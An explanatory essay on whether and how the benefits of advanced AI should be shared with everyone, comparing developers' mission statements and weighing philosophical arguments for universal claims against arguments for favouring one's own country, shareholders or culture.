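# Sharing the benefits of advanced AI impartially among all people

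## What it means to promise that AI will benefit everyone

Many people who build or study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) believe it should benefit all of humanity, not only the company or country that builds it first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed this as a principle in 2014. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adopted it as its mission, and its rival Anthropic wrote a version into its certificate of incorporation. Each statement is only a sentence or two long, and none specifies how much a person will receive or from whom.

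The promise matters most for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. Authors often name a particular kind of system instead. OpenAI refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Bostrom uses the term superintelligence for a general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive capacities.

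*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) calculates how large the world economy would have to be for 5% of its output to pay every living person a basic income of $40,000 a year. For the 7.6 billion people of 2018, the answer is about $6 quadrillion, some 50 to 75 times world output in 2017, or roughly six doublings. Output per person doubled about every 35 years over the past century, so this growth would take two centuries at the old pace. Bostrom and his co-authors think superintelligence would speed up growth a great deal, though they say that they assume it will arrive and do not argue for it.

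How far the benefits of an invention spread depends partly on what its owners decide. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) opens with two examples. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations to protect their business, while mothers and children died in births it could have made safer. When the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, the company filed an open patent, and other manufacturers used the design without paying royalties.

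### The wordings

Under Bostrom's common good principle, whoever develops superintelligence should do so "only for the benefit of all of humanity" and be guided by widely shared ethical ideals. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group summary of his book *Superintelligence*, he wanted people to agree on this early, while nobody knows who stands to gain most. He also recognized that early agreement is hard to get because few people yet think the project is important.

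Three years later, a conference at Asilomar produced the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles that about 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed. Three of them concern shared benefit. Under principle 14, AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". The psychologist Joshua Greene, interviewed by Conn (2018) for *AI Should Provide a Shared Benefit for as Many People as Possible*, summarized this principle as a message to whoever develops advanced AI first: "It's not yours." Under principle 15, the prosperity that AI creates should go "to benefit all of humanity". Principle 23 is close to Bostrom's, but it specifies that superintelligence should benefit all humanity "rather than one state or organization", a contrast he had left unstated.

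OpenAI has worded its aim of benefiting everyone in different ways over time. Fortune (2026) found in the company's filings that in 2016 and 2017 it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". Its 2018 Charter states its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and adds that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", meaning a duty to put humanity's interests before its own. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published by its chief executive in April 2026, kept the mission sentence, left out the fiduciary duty, and set the goal of putting general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible". The trade publication OODA Loop, in *OpenAI Posts Five-Principle Framework for AGI, Altman Concedes Bigger Role*, called this OpenAI's most prominent statement of intent since the Charter.

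Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Willison (2026) transcribed that purpose from copies of Anthropic's certificates of incorporation. In 2021, the purpose was to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Every later version up to 2024 replaces that phrase with "for the long term benefit of humanity".

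These phrases express different commitments. Suppose a programme reaches nine people in ten, and nobody can find a way to reach the tenth. A developer who promised to benefit as many people as possible has kept that promise, but one who promised to benefit all of humanity has broken it, at least if "all" means each person. "Humanity" can also mean the species as a whole, as in "penicillin benefited humanity", and then a large total gain is enough, however it is distributed. "Long term benefit of humanity" leans towards this collective reading and extends it to future generations, so a developer could honour it with gains that reach only people not yet born. Of these wordings, only OpenAI's from 2016 and 2017 mentions how evenly the benefits should be divided.

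Several of the academics who spoke to Conn wanted changes or clarifications. Susan Craw, an AI researcher, took principle 14 to cover AI technologies as a whole, so that a single product for a small group would not breach it. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineers' association IEEE, wanted an extra clause to make clear that people should benefit regardless of what they can afford. The philosopher Patrick Lin had a deeper worry, that aiming to benefit as many people as possible is consequentialist. Consequentialism judges actions by their results, so it can permit severe harm to a small group when everyone else gains enough. Lin's objection has less force against a promise to benefit each person, because a developer cannot keep that promise by sacrificing a minority.

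Bostrom and colleagues word the promise more precisely than any of the companies do. They say that everyone who is alive when superintelligence arrives, or whom its arrival could harm, should get some share of the benefit as compensation for the risk. Their example is a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but shares the risk.

### Benefit, access and a say

To benefit someone is to make their life go better than it otherwise would have. Material benefit is narrower and covers only goods, services or money that a person actually receives, rather than the opportunity to obtain them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies. They count indirect benefits too, such as a public service that runs on AI or a payment from AI profits.

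A person can receive a material benefit from AI and still lose overall. For example, a translator might lose $20,000 a year of work to AI and gain free software worth $500 to her. None of the promises makes clear whether her loss counts against her gain. This may be their largest gap when applied to transformative AI, which could replace a great deal of paid work.

Access is the opportunity to use a system. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that about two billion people have no internet connection, so even a free chatbot is not accessible to them. Others will benefit without access, such as a patient who recovers on a drug that a laboratory found with AI. Having a say means having influence over how companies build and deploy these systems, and a company could give everyone access while still making every decision itself. Altman distinguishes the two when he writes that OpenAI must give everyone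 access and that, in addition, democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI.

*AI Benefits Post 2*, a blog post by a researcher then at OpenAI, puts wellbeing first among the aims of a plan for sharing benefits, followed by equality, autonomy and democratisation as separate goals. The researcher conceded that he had not come close to working out how to pursue them all at once. He also warned against confusing benefit with alignment, the effort to make AI do what people want. A system that perfectly follows its owner's instructions is aligned with the owner, who may not care about anyone else's welfare.

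### Three senses of impartiality

Impartiality means giving no one's interests extra weight because of who they are or which group they belong to. In practice, people use the word for at least three things. Suppose a doctor has one dose of a drug and two patients. If she gives it all to the sicker patient because it will do more good there, she gives equal weight to each patient's interests, but the other patient gets nothing. If she gives each patient half, their shares are equal, even if half a dose cures neither of them. If she tosses a coin, she uses a procedure that favours no one, but she may treat the healthier patient.

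Giving people equal weight means giving them equal shares only when their claims are equally strong. The philosopher John Broome, whom Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote, holds that "equal claims require equal satisfaction", that stronger claims require more, and that weaker ones still require some. The procedural sense has a special appeal for AI because, as Bostrom and colleagues point out, nobody knows for certain who will build superintelligence, or where. They compare this with the veil of ignorance, John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. Most actors would rather have a moderate gain for certain than a small chance of an enormous one, so they have reason to agree now on something like an insurance scheme. The comparison is imperfect because some countries are plainly more likely to win than others, and the reason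 to agree weakens as the likely winners become clearer.

Suppose a company puts a medical AI online in English only, free to anyone in the world, with the same allowance of questions for each person. Access is formally equal, but the material benefit is not, because a woman in Niger who speaks only Hausa gets nothing. The company gave her interests equal weight if it had money for only one language, counted everyone's health alike, and found that English would prevent the most illness. It did not if it could also have paid for Hausa but spent the money on a less useful English feature because its paying customers speak English. The procedure needs a separate check, since the company may have applied the same rule to every language without asking any Hausa speakers about the rule. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 includes language, along with race and sex, among the distinctions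 that must not affect a person's rights.

### Four questions for any such promise

Anyone who promises that AI will benefit everyone, or wants to hold someone to that promise, has to know who benefits, in what form, under which rule for dividing the benefits, and at whose expense.

The form of a benefit matters because a recipient may be able to use one kind and not another. A country without engineers can do little with computing power, for example, but nearly any country can make some use of money. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. In their summary of the paper, Clare, Manning and Dennis distinguish between sharing resources, sharing access and sharing profits.

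The main distinction is between promising everyone something and promising everyone an equal amount. Bostrom and colleagues argue that in a world of vast wealth, the first matters most. If a state became so rich that 0.1% of its output could give everybody on Earth an excellent life, sharing that 0.1% rather than nothing would do far more good than raising the share from 0.1% to 10%. This argument holds for needs that money can satisfy. It is much weaker against objections to the inequality itself, or to the power that comes with the other 99.9%.

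Whatever goes to everyone comes at the expense of the people who would otherwise have kept it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh allow inventors and investors a larger return than other people and reject only an exclusive claim to the gains. This leaves open how much larger the return can be. The table compares the wordings on the four questions; a dash means that the text has no answer.

| Text | Who benefits | In what form | By which rule | At whose expense |
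|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's common good principle, 2014 | all of humanity | – | – | – |
| OpenAI filings, 2016–17 | humanity as a whole | – | as widely and evenly as possible | no need for a financial return |
| Asilomar principle 14, 2017 | as many people as possible | benefit and empowerment | reach the largest number | – |
| Asilomar principle 15, 2017 | all of humanity | economic prosperity | share broadly | – |
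| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | all of humanity | – | no undue concentration of power | employees and stakeholders, where their interests conflict with broad benefit |
| Anthropic certificate, up to 2024 | humanity, in the long term | – | – | – |
| Bostrom and colleagues, 2020 | everyone alive at the transition or at risk from it | – | some share for each | – |

### Country, shareholders and culture

Paying for the promise to benefit everyone also brings it into conflict with other commitments, including loyalty to one's own country. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) observes that rivalry between the United States and China, the two leading developers, strongly influences how AI's benefits spread to everyone else. A government that sees AI as a contest has a motive to keep the gains at home or offer them to allies first. It can also say, with some justification, that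 it answers to its own citizens.

Shareholders' interests can also compete with a promise to benefit everyone. OpenAI's tax form for 2022 described its aim as AI that benefits humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", but The Fletcher School reports that the form it filed in late 2025 omitted those words. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its business is now a public benefit corporation that must advance the mission and consider the interests of all stakeholders. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) stresses a concession from that restructuring under which directors may consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. That rule would not obviously cover decisions about prices or about which countries get a product first.

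A developer can favour a culture without intending to. The company with the English-only medical AI may have overlooked Hausa speakers because it hired, tested and sold among people who speak English. Translation would solve only part of the problem if the advice still assumed a nearby hospital or a particular kind of family. Under Asilomar principle 11, AI systems should be compatible with "cultural diversity", while Bostrom's principle and Asilomar's principle 23 both call for "widely shared" ethical ideals. One system may not be able to satisfy both demands where cultures disagree. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest developing new applications jointly with people in the parts of the world that markets have served badly, which would give those people some influence over what counts as a benefit.

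## Arguments that every person has a claim to benefit

Bostrom and colleagues would give everyone a share in the benefits of superintelligence as compensation for its risks. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, in a July 2026 paper, mention compensation for risk only in passing. They offer five other arguments and think that, taken together, these show that people everywhere have a claim on advanced technology, even if they did nothing to create it.

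Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that advanced technologies belong to the whole world, which they call the Central Claim. They mean that "everyone has a claim to benefit materially from their invention and use". "Everyone" means each person, not each country or the species. The claim does not include a right to govern the technology. They think people probably have that right too, but it would need a separate argument.

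A technology counts as "advanced" here only if it profoundly affects many aspects of life, as the steam engine did, and people can expect enormous value from it if they distribute and use it well. The secret forceps and the freely licensed seat belt probably don't qualify, since each changed only one area of life, so they illustrate the Central Claim without strictly falling under it. If AI turns out to be disappointing, the claim may not apply to it either.

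The claim is pro tanto, meaning that it has real weight but stronger considerations can outweigh it. For example, a government could restrict a model that helps people build weapons and pass on its benefits through safer services. The claim also doesn't specify how benefits must be shared. A company could satisfy it by giving a system away, selling it cheaply, supplying it through a public service or sharing the profits, though Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that markets alone will be enough for AI. Both work at Google DeepMind, and they state in a disclaimer that the views are their own. A standard this flexible leaves a company like their employer a lot of freedom, though their affiliation does not weaken the arguments.

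### Human rights and essential goods

The human rights argument starts from the premise that every person has a right to what a minimally decent life requires, such as food, health care, schooling and shelter. Modern societies use technology to provide nearly all of these. So if a technology is the only way, or the best available way, to secure someone's right, that person has a claim to benefit from it. In urgent cases, the claim can override the owner's wish to keep the technology exclusive. On this view, a woman in obstructed labour in 1650 had a claim against the Chamberlens, because the alternatives to forceps were often fatal.

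Article 27 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1948) supports the argument more directly. Its first paragraph gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits", and its second protects the "moral and material interests" of anyone who produces a scientific work. Utrecht University's *Article 27* interprets the article as protecting both users and scientists. Latin American delegates argued for the sharing right because they thought countries needed access to science to develop. René Cassin, a French jurist who helped draft the Declaration, saw science as part of humanity's common heritage. But according to PBS's *How science became a human right*, the international community has given this right little attention. Article 27 also doesn't specify how large anyone's share should be or who must provide it.

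Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that few people today need AI for their rights to be secure, with exceptions such as systems that forecast extreme weather. They expect more exceptions over time, partly because what a right entitles people to changes with technology. If AI makes much better medicine cheap, a decent level of health care may come to include it. They also point to mobile phones, which helped people in poor countries earn a living and get information without waiting decades for better institutions.

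Libertarians deny that a right to life implies a right to the means of living. Nozick (1974) argued in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* that other people may already have rights over the things a person needs to live. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh appeal instead to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's remark that everyone except an ethical egoist recognizes some minimal duty to people threatened with starvation. This will persuade most readers, but it does not refute Nozick, who could agree that helping is good and still deny that the starving person has a right to help.

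Two views of human rights differ on who has the duty to fulfil them. On one view, a person's own state must act first, and if it fails, the duty passes to richer states and then to whoever is best able to help, which could be an AI company. On the other view, everyone has the duty from the start, with some freedom over how to fulfil it. Each party should do its fair share, and may have to do more when others do nothing.

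The argument from basic needs is probably the strongest of the five for the people it covers. About one person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, and over a billion lack essential goods and services. But the claim ends once a person's basic needs are met, so an engineer in Oslo with a good doctor has no such claim.

### Doing a great deal of good at little cost

The argument from beneficence, the duty to do good, is meant to apply more widely. Its simplest version relies on act consequentialism, which requires everyone to bring about the best overall result they can. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh avoid relying on so demanding a theory and use the weaker principle that people ought to do an extraordinary amount of good when they can do it at "little or minor cost" to themselves. Developers of advanced technology can often do this by distributing its benefits widely, so it would be wrong of them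 not to.

The seat belt fits this principle well. Volvo gave up royalties but went on selling cars, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. AI is a harder case because it is expensive to build. They reply that costs should be judged relative to gains, and that most of these costs are small compared with the gains from sharing advanced AI with the world.

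The principle was attractive because it required only modest sacrifices, but in this form it could require large ones. If any cost counts as minor when the gain is vast enough, a company might have to give up nearly all its profits, which is close to what act consequentialism would require. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge a rival view that the absolute cost to the giver always matters, and say that this view needs more scrutiny.

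Training a model costs the same however many people use it afterwards, while sharing it with one more person uses some computing power and may lose a sale. But investors decide whether to fund the training before the model exists, and they may refuse if they expect to give most of the profit away. The cost of sharing therefore includes the value of any good technology that nobody builds as a result.

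In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked technology leaders to support a $3 billion global AI fund. According to Malay Mail's *UN chief warns AI cannot be left to ‘whims’* (2026), he called this less than 1% of the annual revenue of a single tech company. That is true only of a company with revenue above $300 billion. For one with revenue of $30 billion, it would be 10%. The fund would also come to only $1.50 for each of the two billion people without an internet connection, so it may not buy anything extraordinarily good, even if the cost is minor for the largest companies.

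Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe beneficence as uncapped because it still applies after people's basic needs are met. But under the weaker principle, the giver's duty ends when helping would require more than a minor sacrifice. The duty may not cover everyone either, because helping the people who are hardest to reach might require too much. A duty to do good also doesn't always give a particular person a claim. If I ought to give to charity and choose a hospital in Peru, a patient in Nepal cannot complain that I took something from her.

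### The luck of birthplace

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. In a country where output per person is below $1,000 a year, hardly anyone can earn the average income of a rich country, however hard they work. Many people think it unfair for some to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, a kind of view philosophers call luck egalitarianism. If they are right, the fortunate have a responsibility to make the world fairer. Spreading the benefits of technology is an effective way to do this, because technology strongly influences which countries prosper.

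A critic can accept that birthplace is a matter of luck but deny that luck alone creates duties. Suppose lightning destroys a farmer's barn in Bolivia. A farmer in Canada whose barn is still standing did not cause the loss, and the two have never dealt with each other. It would be kind to send money, but it is less clear that the Canadian farmer has a duty to do so. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh say that defenders may "simply dig in and hold the line", since most people think fairness matters. They add that duties of justice can have several sources, including shared economic institutions. Neither reply shows that unfairness alone creates a duty, and the second relies on a different argument.

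Another objection is that money might equalize people's chances better than technology would. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that technology has unusually large effects on later opportunities and that rich countries are not transferring the necessary money. The objection also does little to weaken the Central Claim, which allows a company to share profits instead of access.

The argument applies to everyone whose birthplace left them with worse prospects than other people, although its proponents describe it as applying to everyone. A child born to wealthy parents in Geneva has no complaint of this kind, and when she grows up she may have a duty to those who do. The claim extends well beyond basic needs, for as long as birthplace affects people's prospects. On some accounts the duty belongs only to states, while others include companies and individuals.

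### The shared stock of knowledge

Modern AI depends on the work of Leibniz, Boole and countless others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this inheritance the global tree of knowledge and draw two arguments from it. In the historical argument, science is a cooperative practice that has lasted for generations, and people who use its shared knowledge should add to it. Developers can do so by publishing results, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think they should also spend some of the money they make on the health and education of the people who keep the practice going.

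The other argument is that people who contribute to AI now should get a fair return, because AI companies need the educated workers, electricity grids, minerals, public research and internet text that they supply. *AI's existential crisis* (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2026) makes the related argument that the public "funds and fuels" AI and should demand more than promises of economic growth.

The best-known objection to debts of this kind is Nozick's public address system. In Nozick's example, your neighbours set up a loudspeaker and assign each adult one day a year to play records and tell stories. You have enjoyed listening now and then when your turn comes on day 139. Nozick thinks you have no obligation to give up your day, because nobody asked whether you wanted the arrangement. *Nozick on Our Debt to Society*, published by the Mises Institute, a libertarian research institute, quotes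 him extending the point to all of civilization. He argues that benefiting from what long-forgotten people did creates no "general floating debt" that society can collect.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers, unlike passive listeners, collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it, like a neighbour who records the broadcasts and sells them. This difference is real but may not be enough. Surveyors use Euclid's geometry for profit, and nobody thinks they owe Greece a share of their earnings. The reply is stronger for living contributors who had no say, such as writers whose work companies used as training data.

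They also note that Nozick was concerned with debts that others may collect by force, so a developer could still have a moral duty to give something back. But Nozick's position was stronger. The legal philosopher Herbert Hart had proposed that people who benefit from a fair cooperative scheme owe its other members similar cooperation. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick argues against this principle, as well as the idea that people may enforce every obligation.

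Even if contributors deserve a return, not everyone is obviously a contributor. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give the examples of fishers, farmers, young children and the inhabitants of remote islands. They answer that nobody can trace all the contributions behind an AI system, so the best way to repay the contributors in practice is to benefit everyone. That is a good reason to include a fisher who may have contributed something, but it does not show that a newborn baby, who certainly has not, has a claim of her own. For children, they appeal instead to the need to invest in the next generation of contributors.

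If benefits are shared as a return for contributions, they could also go mostly to people who are already well off. A rich country with good universities and high taxes has probably contributed more to AI than a poor one, and its citizens could ask for more in return. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that people may disagree about whether the shares should be equal. Companies can also argue that they have already paid many contributors through wages, taxes and purchases, though it is doubtful that rare earth miners are paid fairly.

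If the earth is owned in common, even a newborn baby who has contributed nothing has a claim to benefit. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that the earth in its uncultivated state is the common property of all, and the philosophers Hillel Steiner and Peter Vallentyne have defended a global trust for natural resources. If everyone owns those resources, a company that uses them to build data centres owes everyone something. The payment might be small, though, because raw materials probably account for little of an AI system's value. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh list common ownership as further support but do not rely on it.

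### Unjust global institutions

The fifth argument concerns the rules of the world economy and does not depend on who contributed to AI. People across the world depend on one another through trade. International rules and sanctions constrain them, and few can opt out of this system. Many philosophers think that such a system must meet standards of justice, as a state must, although they disagree about how demanding the standards are. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the present system fails to meet even the less demanding ones. Hunger affects 650 million people, and 150 million children are too short for their age because of poor nutrition.

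Some critics of the global economy blame particular rules as well as the overall result. Trade rules often protect industries in rich countries and expose those in poor ones. Under what the philosopher Thomas Pogge calls the international resource privilege, whoever controls a country's government can sell its natural resources, however they came to power. Companies can also avoid liability for harm they do abroad. When a system is unjust, the people who take part in it share a duty to fix it, and sharing the benefits of AI is one way to do that.

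One objection is that governments wrote these rules and so should fix them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that wealthy states may have the first responsibility, but argue that AI companies have some too, because they benefit from global supply chains, they can help when states do not, and technology strongly affects which countries develop. The supply chain argument may support something narrower than the Central Claim. If a company profits from an unfairly low price for cobalt, it seems to owe something to the cobalt miners before it owes anything to people in general.

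Whether the rules do more harm than good is also partly an empirical question. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who warn that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made by joining the world economy. The warning supports sharing AI's benefits, but it also implies that the system has done those countries some good. The birthplace argument avoids this dispute because it does not depend on what caused the inequality.

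As with birthplace, the argument gives claims to some people and duties to others. A shareholder in London who profits from unfair trade rules has no claim to a remedy for them. Under a weak theory of justice, the claims last until everyone has enough, but they may last much longer under a demanding one.

### What the inventor can claim

All five arguments start from the people who might benefit, whereas a libertarian starts from the person who made the goods. *Present Payments, Past Wrongs* sets out the rule that goods belong to those who made or found them, or who got them from others by agreement. Under this rule, anyone else's need is a reason for the owner to be generous, but it gives nobody a right to the goods.

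Nozick adds a condition, adapted from John Locke, that taking something nobody owns must not leave others worse off than if they were still free to use it. So a person who owns the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes, but a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may, because everyone else still has the chemicals and nobody had the drug before. By this reasoning the Chamberlens did mothers no injustice, because steel was as easy to get as before and the women were no worse off than if the family had never lived. Nozick also excludes losses from ordinary competition, so a translator who loses her income to AI would have no complaint under his condition.

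Nozick's view of patents is less favourable to AI companies. He says a patent should not stop a second inventor from using a device she thought of herself. He also suggests that a patent should last about as long as independent discovery would have taken if nobody had known of the invention. The Chamberlens kept their forceps so secret that Jan Palfijn had to invent a similar instrument for himself, and he did not publish it until 1723, more than a century after theirs. Nozick's rule might therefore have given the family a very long patent. Several companies are building similar AI systems at about the same time, so the rule would give any one of them only a short period of exclusive control.

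Other libertarians would not allow even that. Kinsella (2013), in *The Case Against Intellectual Property*, calls patents and copyrights state-granted monopoly privileges that undermine people's property in physical things. Lehto (2025), in *A Point So Fundamental*, finds no fully coherent view of intellectual property in Nozick and thinks his time limit seems somewhat ad hoc. Crooked Timber's *Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016) criticizes Nozick for discussing at length how past injustices might be corrected in theory, then treating existing property as if people had acquired it justly. This objection matters for any company whose wealth depends on past wrongs or, on Nozick's own view of taxation, on public money.

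Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make a more basic objection. Even if I own myself, it does not follow that I can oblige everyone else not to copy what I invent. A defender of exclusive rights has to explain how one person's act can bind billions of others, especially if some of them have claims of their own. This is a good objection to patents and copyrights, but it has less force against secrecy. The Chamberlens did not need anyone to respect a property right, because they could simply keep the instrument hidden. Criticizing them for that requires a duty to help.

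Inventors may also deserve a reward for effort and skill. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept this and add that a fair return encourages people to keep inventing. They also note that luck plays a part in discovery, as when a stray Petri dish led to penicillin. Binns, in a dissertation on the ethics of patents, argues that on any plausible account of what people deserve, other systems could distribute rewards at least as well as patents do. The Central Claim rules out only exclusive benefit, so it allows large rewards and patents that expire.

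### Whether the five arguments are enough together

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the five arguments overlap enough to support their conclusion in most cases, though they do not say that any single argument proves it. The table defines who has a claim, and where that claim ends, more strictly than they do.

| Argument | Who has a claim | Where it ends | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | people with unmet basic needs | when they have what they need | their own state, then whoever can help |
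| Beneficence | people whom others can help cheaply | when the cost is no longer minor | whoever can do great good at little cost |
| Birthplace | people born with worse prospects | when birthplace no longer matters | fortunate states, perhaps companies and individuals |
| Shared knowledge | contributors, presumed to be everyone | at a fair return | those who profit from the knowledge |
| Global institutions | people whom the rules treat unjustly | when the rules are just | wealthy states and beneficiaries, then whoever can help |

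Nearly all the arguments support the claim of a hungry child in Niger, so someone who rejects one or two of them can still accept it. Fewer support the claim of a prosperous dentist in Zurich, whose needs are met, who was lucky in where she was born and who does well in the world economy. Beneficence gives developers little reason to single her out, so her claim depends almost entirely on the argument from shared knowledge, the one Nozick attacked most directly. The case for including everyone is therefore weakest for the people who need help least. If AI took the dentist's job and savings, however, she might have a claim based on human rights.

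Palmer (1990) writes in *Are Patents and Copyrights Morally Justified?* that five plausible arguments for one conclusion generally justify it better than a single argument does. He was discussing arguments for private property, so defenders of exclusive ownership can use the same reasoning. That reasoning also works best when the arguments are independent, but the arguments from human rights, birthplace and global institutions all rely at some point on the idea that when states fail to act, their duty passes to whoever can help. Someone who rejects that idea could accept that billions of people have a claim against governments and still deny that most of them have one against an AI company.

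The arguments also support different amounts. Human rights require enough for a decent life, shared knowledge requires a fair return, and the birthplace argument could require far more than either. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude only that "something significant is owed to all", and that the amount depends on factors such as how serious people's needs are, how much the technology can achieve and whether states are doing their share. Suppose a company makes a $100 billion profit from advanced AI and gives 8% of it away as one dollar for each of 8 billion people. For someone who lives on less than $3 a day, the dollar is more than a third of a day's income, while the dentist in Zurich would not notice it. The company has shared some of the benefit, but the Central Claim does not settle whether it has shared enough.

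## Arguments for favouring one's own country, shareholders or culture

Even if everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced AI, some people may have a stronger one. Governments answer to their own citizens, and managers have promised to look after their investors' money. Philosophers use the term "special duties" for duties people have towards particular others because of a relationship, such as shared citizenship or a contract. The Central Claim leaves room for special duties because stronger considerations can outweigh it. A special duty might justify giving Americans a larger share of the gains from American AI than Nigerians, but it is harder to see how it could justify leaving Nigerians with nothing.

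### Sharing a state or a nation

According to cosmopolitanism, principles of justice apply to all persons equally, whatever their country. Nagel rejected this in a 2005 paper, *The Problem of Global Justice*. He thought undeserved inequalities, such as those that come from having rich parents, are unjust only when they arise under laws that a state enforces in the name of the people who must obey them. Americans have to obey American law and are partly responsible for it, so a poor American can demand a justification for how it treats him. No government makes law in the name of the whole world. Nagel accepted duties to prevent starvation and murder everywhere, but as humanitarian duties, not duties of justice.

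Suppose AI doubles American incomes and puts truck drivers out of work in both Ohio and Ghana. On Nagel's view, the driver in Ohio can ask Congress why shareholders received the gains and he did not. The driver in Ghana can ask for help if he is going hungry, but he has no grounds to complain about the inequality itself.

Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, spells out a premise that Nagel left mostly implicit, that an inequality can be unjust only if some agent is responsible for it. Millions of people buying and selling can produce large inequalities without anyone doing wrong. A state can be responsible for the result because it makes decisions centrally and can enforce them, but world trade has no such central authority. Miklosi then rejects this version of the argument too. He denies that injustice always requires a responsible agent, and argues that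 even if it did, Nagel's reasoning would apply standards of justice to the system of states as a whole and not to each state separately.

Other critics say that states and international bodies coerce foreigners too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) cites Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel's example of the World Trade Organization. A country that refuses its rules loses access to world markets, so in practice it has no choice. A government that decides which countries may buy advanced computer chips has similar power over people who cannot vote for it. Nagel could reply that the government does not act in those people's name. But then a government would owe less to the people it controls if it never claimed to represent them, which seems backwards.

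If Nagel is right, a country may keep nearly everything left after meeting its humanitarian duties. Rawls is a little more generous in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He allowed inequalities in income and wealth within a country only if they benefit the worst-off, but set no such limit between countries. Instead, he argued that societies with decent, working institutions must help "burdened" societies that lack the skills, resources or political traditions to build their own. This duty of assistance ends once every society has such institutions, and rich countries might fulfil it more through expertise than money.

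Rawls wanted to respect the choices societies make. He imagined two equally rich countries, one of which industrializes and saves while the other prefers a more leisurely life. Decades later the first is twice as wealthy, and Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax it to benefit the second. This reasoning does not transfer well to AI, because few countries ever had the option of building the most advanced systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that Rawls counted some undemocratic societies as well-ordered, so people could end up poor through decisions they had no part in.

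Even so, Rawls's duty of assistance would require a lot. According to *How Demanding Is the Duty of Assistance?*, many of his critics agree that fulfilling it would end much of global poverty. *Global justice without end?* (2005) accepts that the duty should have a cut-off but places it higher than Rawls does, at the point where a society respects everyone's right to an adequate standard of living. Rawls also objected to inequalities that prevent peoples from dealing with each other as equals, for example when they negotiate treaties. Transformative AI might make a country so powerful that countries without it could no longer deal with it as equals. Rawls's theory might then require countries to share AI more widely than ordinary wealth.

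The philosopher David Miller defends partiality on the basis of the nation, a community with a common culture and history, rather than the state's power to coerce. He thinks members of a group have special duties to each other if the group is valuable in itself, it is not inherently unjust, and the duties are essential to the relationship. Two people who felt no duty to help each other would hardly be friends, and Miller thinks something similar is true of compatriots.

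Miller also answers the argument from birthplace. Calling nationality "morally arbitrary" can mean either that nobody is responsible for their nationality or that nationality is a bad reason to treat people differently. The first does not imply the second. Nobody is responsible for being born blind, for example, but blindness is a good reason to give someone extra help. Holtug doubts that this is enough to defend national partiality. Their exchange continues in *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, where Miller says that equality among citizens can rest on their special relationships, which do not exist globally.

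*Does Global Egalitarianism Provide an Impractical and Unattractive Ideal of Justice?* (2008) summarizes Miller's case against worldwide equality. He thinks it would place unacceptable burdens on the most productive countries, undermine national self-determination and give countries less reason to take responsibility for their own future. He would guarantee everyone a basic minimum instead. A country could therefore favour its own citizens when distributing whatever AI produces beyond the cost of that minimum. In *The cosmopolitan strikes back* (2011), Nils Holtug objects that this shows too little concern for the world's worst-off people.

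### Citizenship as a division of labour

*What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (Goodin, 1988) lists ways in which a state must treat foreigners better than its own citizens. A state may let a factory's fumes damage its citizens' property, but not the property of people across the border. American law limited the liability of nuclear reactor operators to $560 million, but Goodin says this limit would not have applied to Canadians if a reactor near Detroit had melted down and polluted Canada. By the same reasoning, a government might accept a risk from AI on behalf of citizens who will share the gains, but it would not have that justification for imposing the risk on foreigners who will not share them.

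One explanation for favouring fellow citizens is that a country is a club whose members make sacrifices for each other's benefit. Goodin thinks this does not fit how countries behave. Countries often deny full membership to guest workers who contribute a great deal. They also keep citizens whose severe disabilities mean they will always cost more than they contribute, and most people are glad of this.

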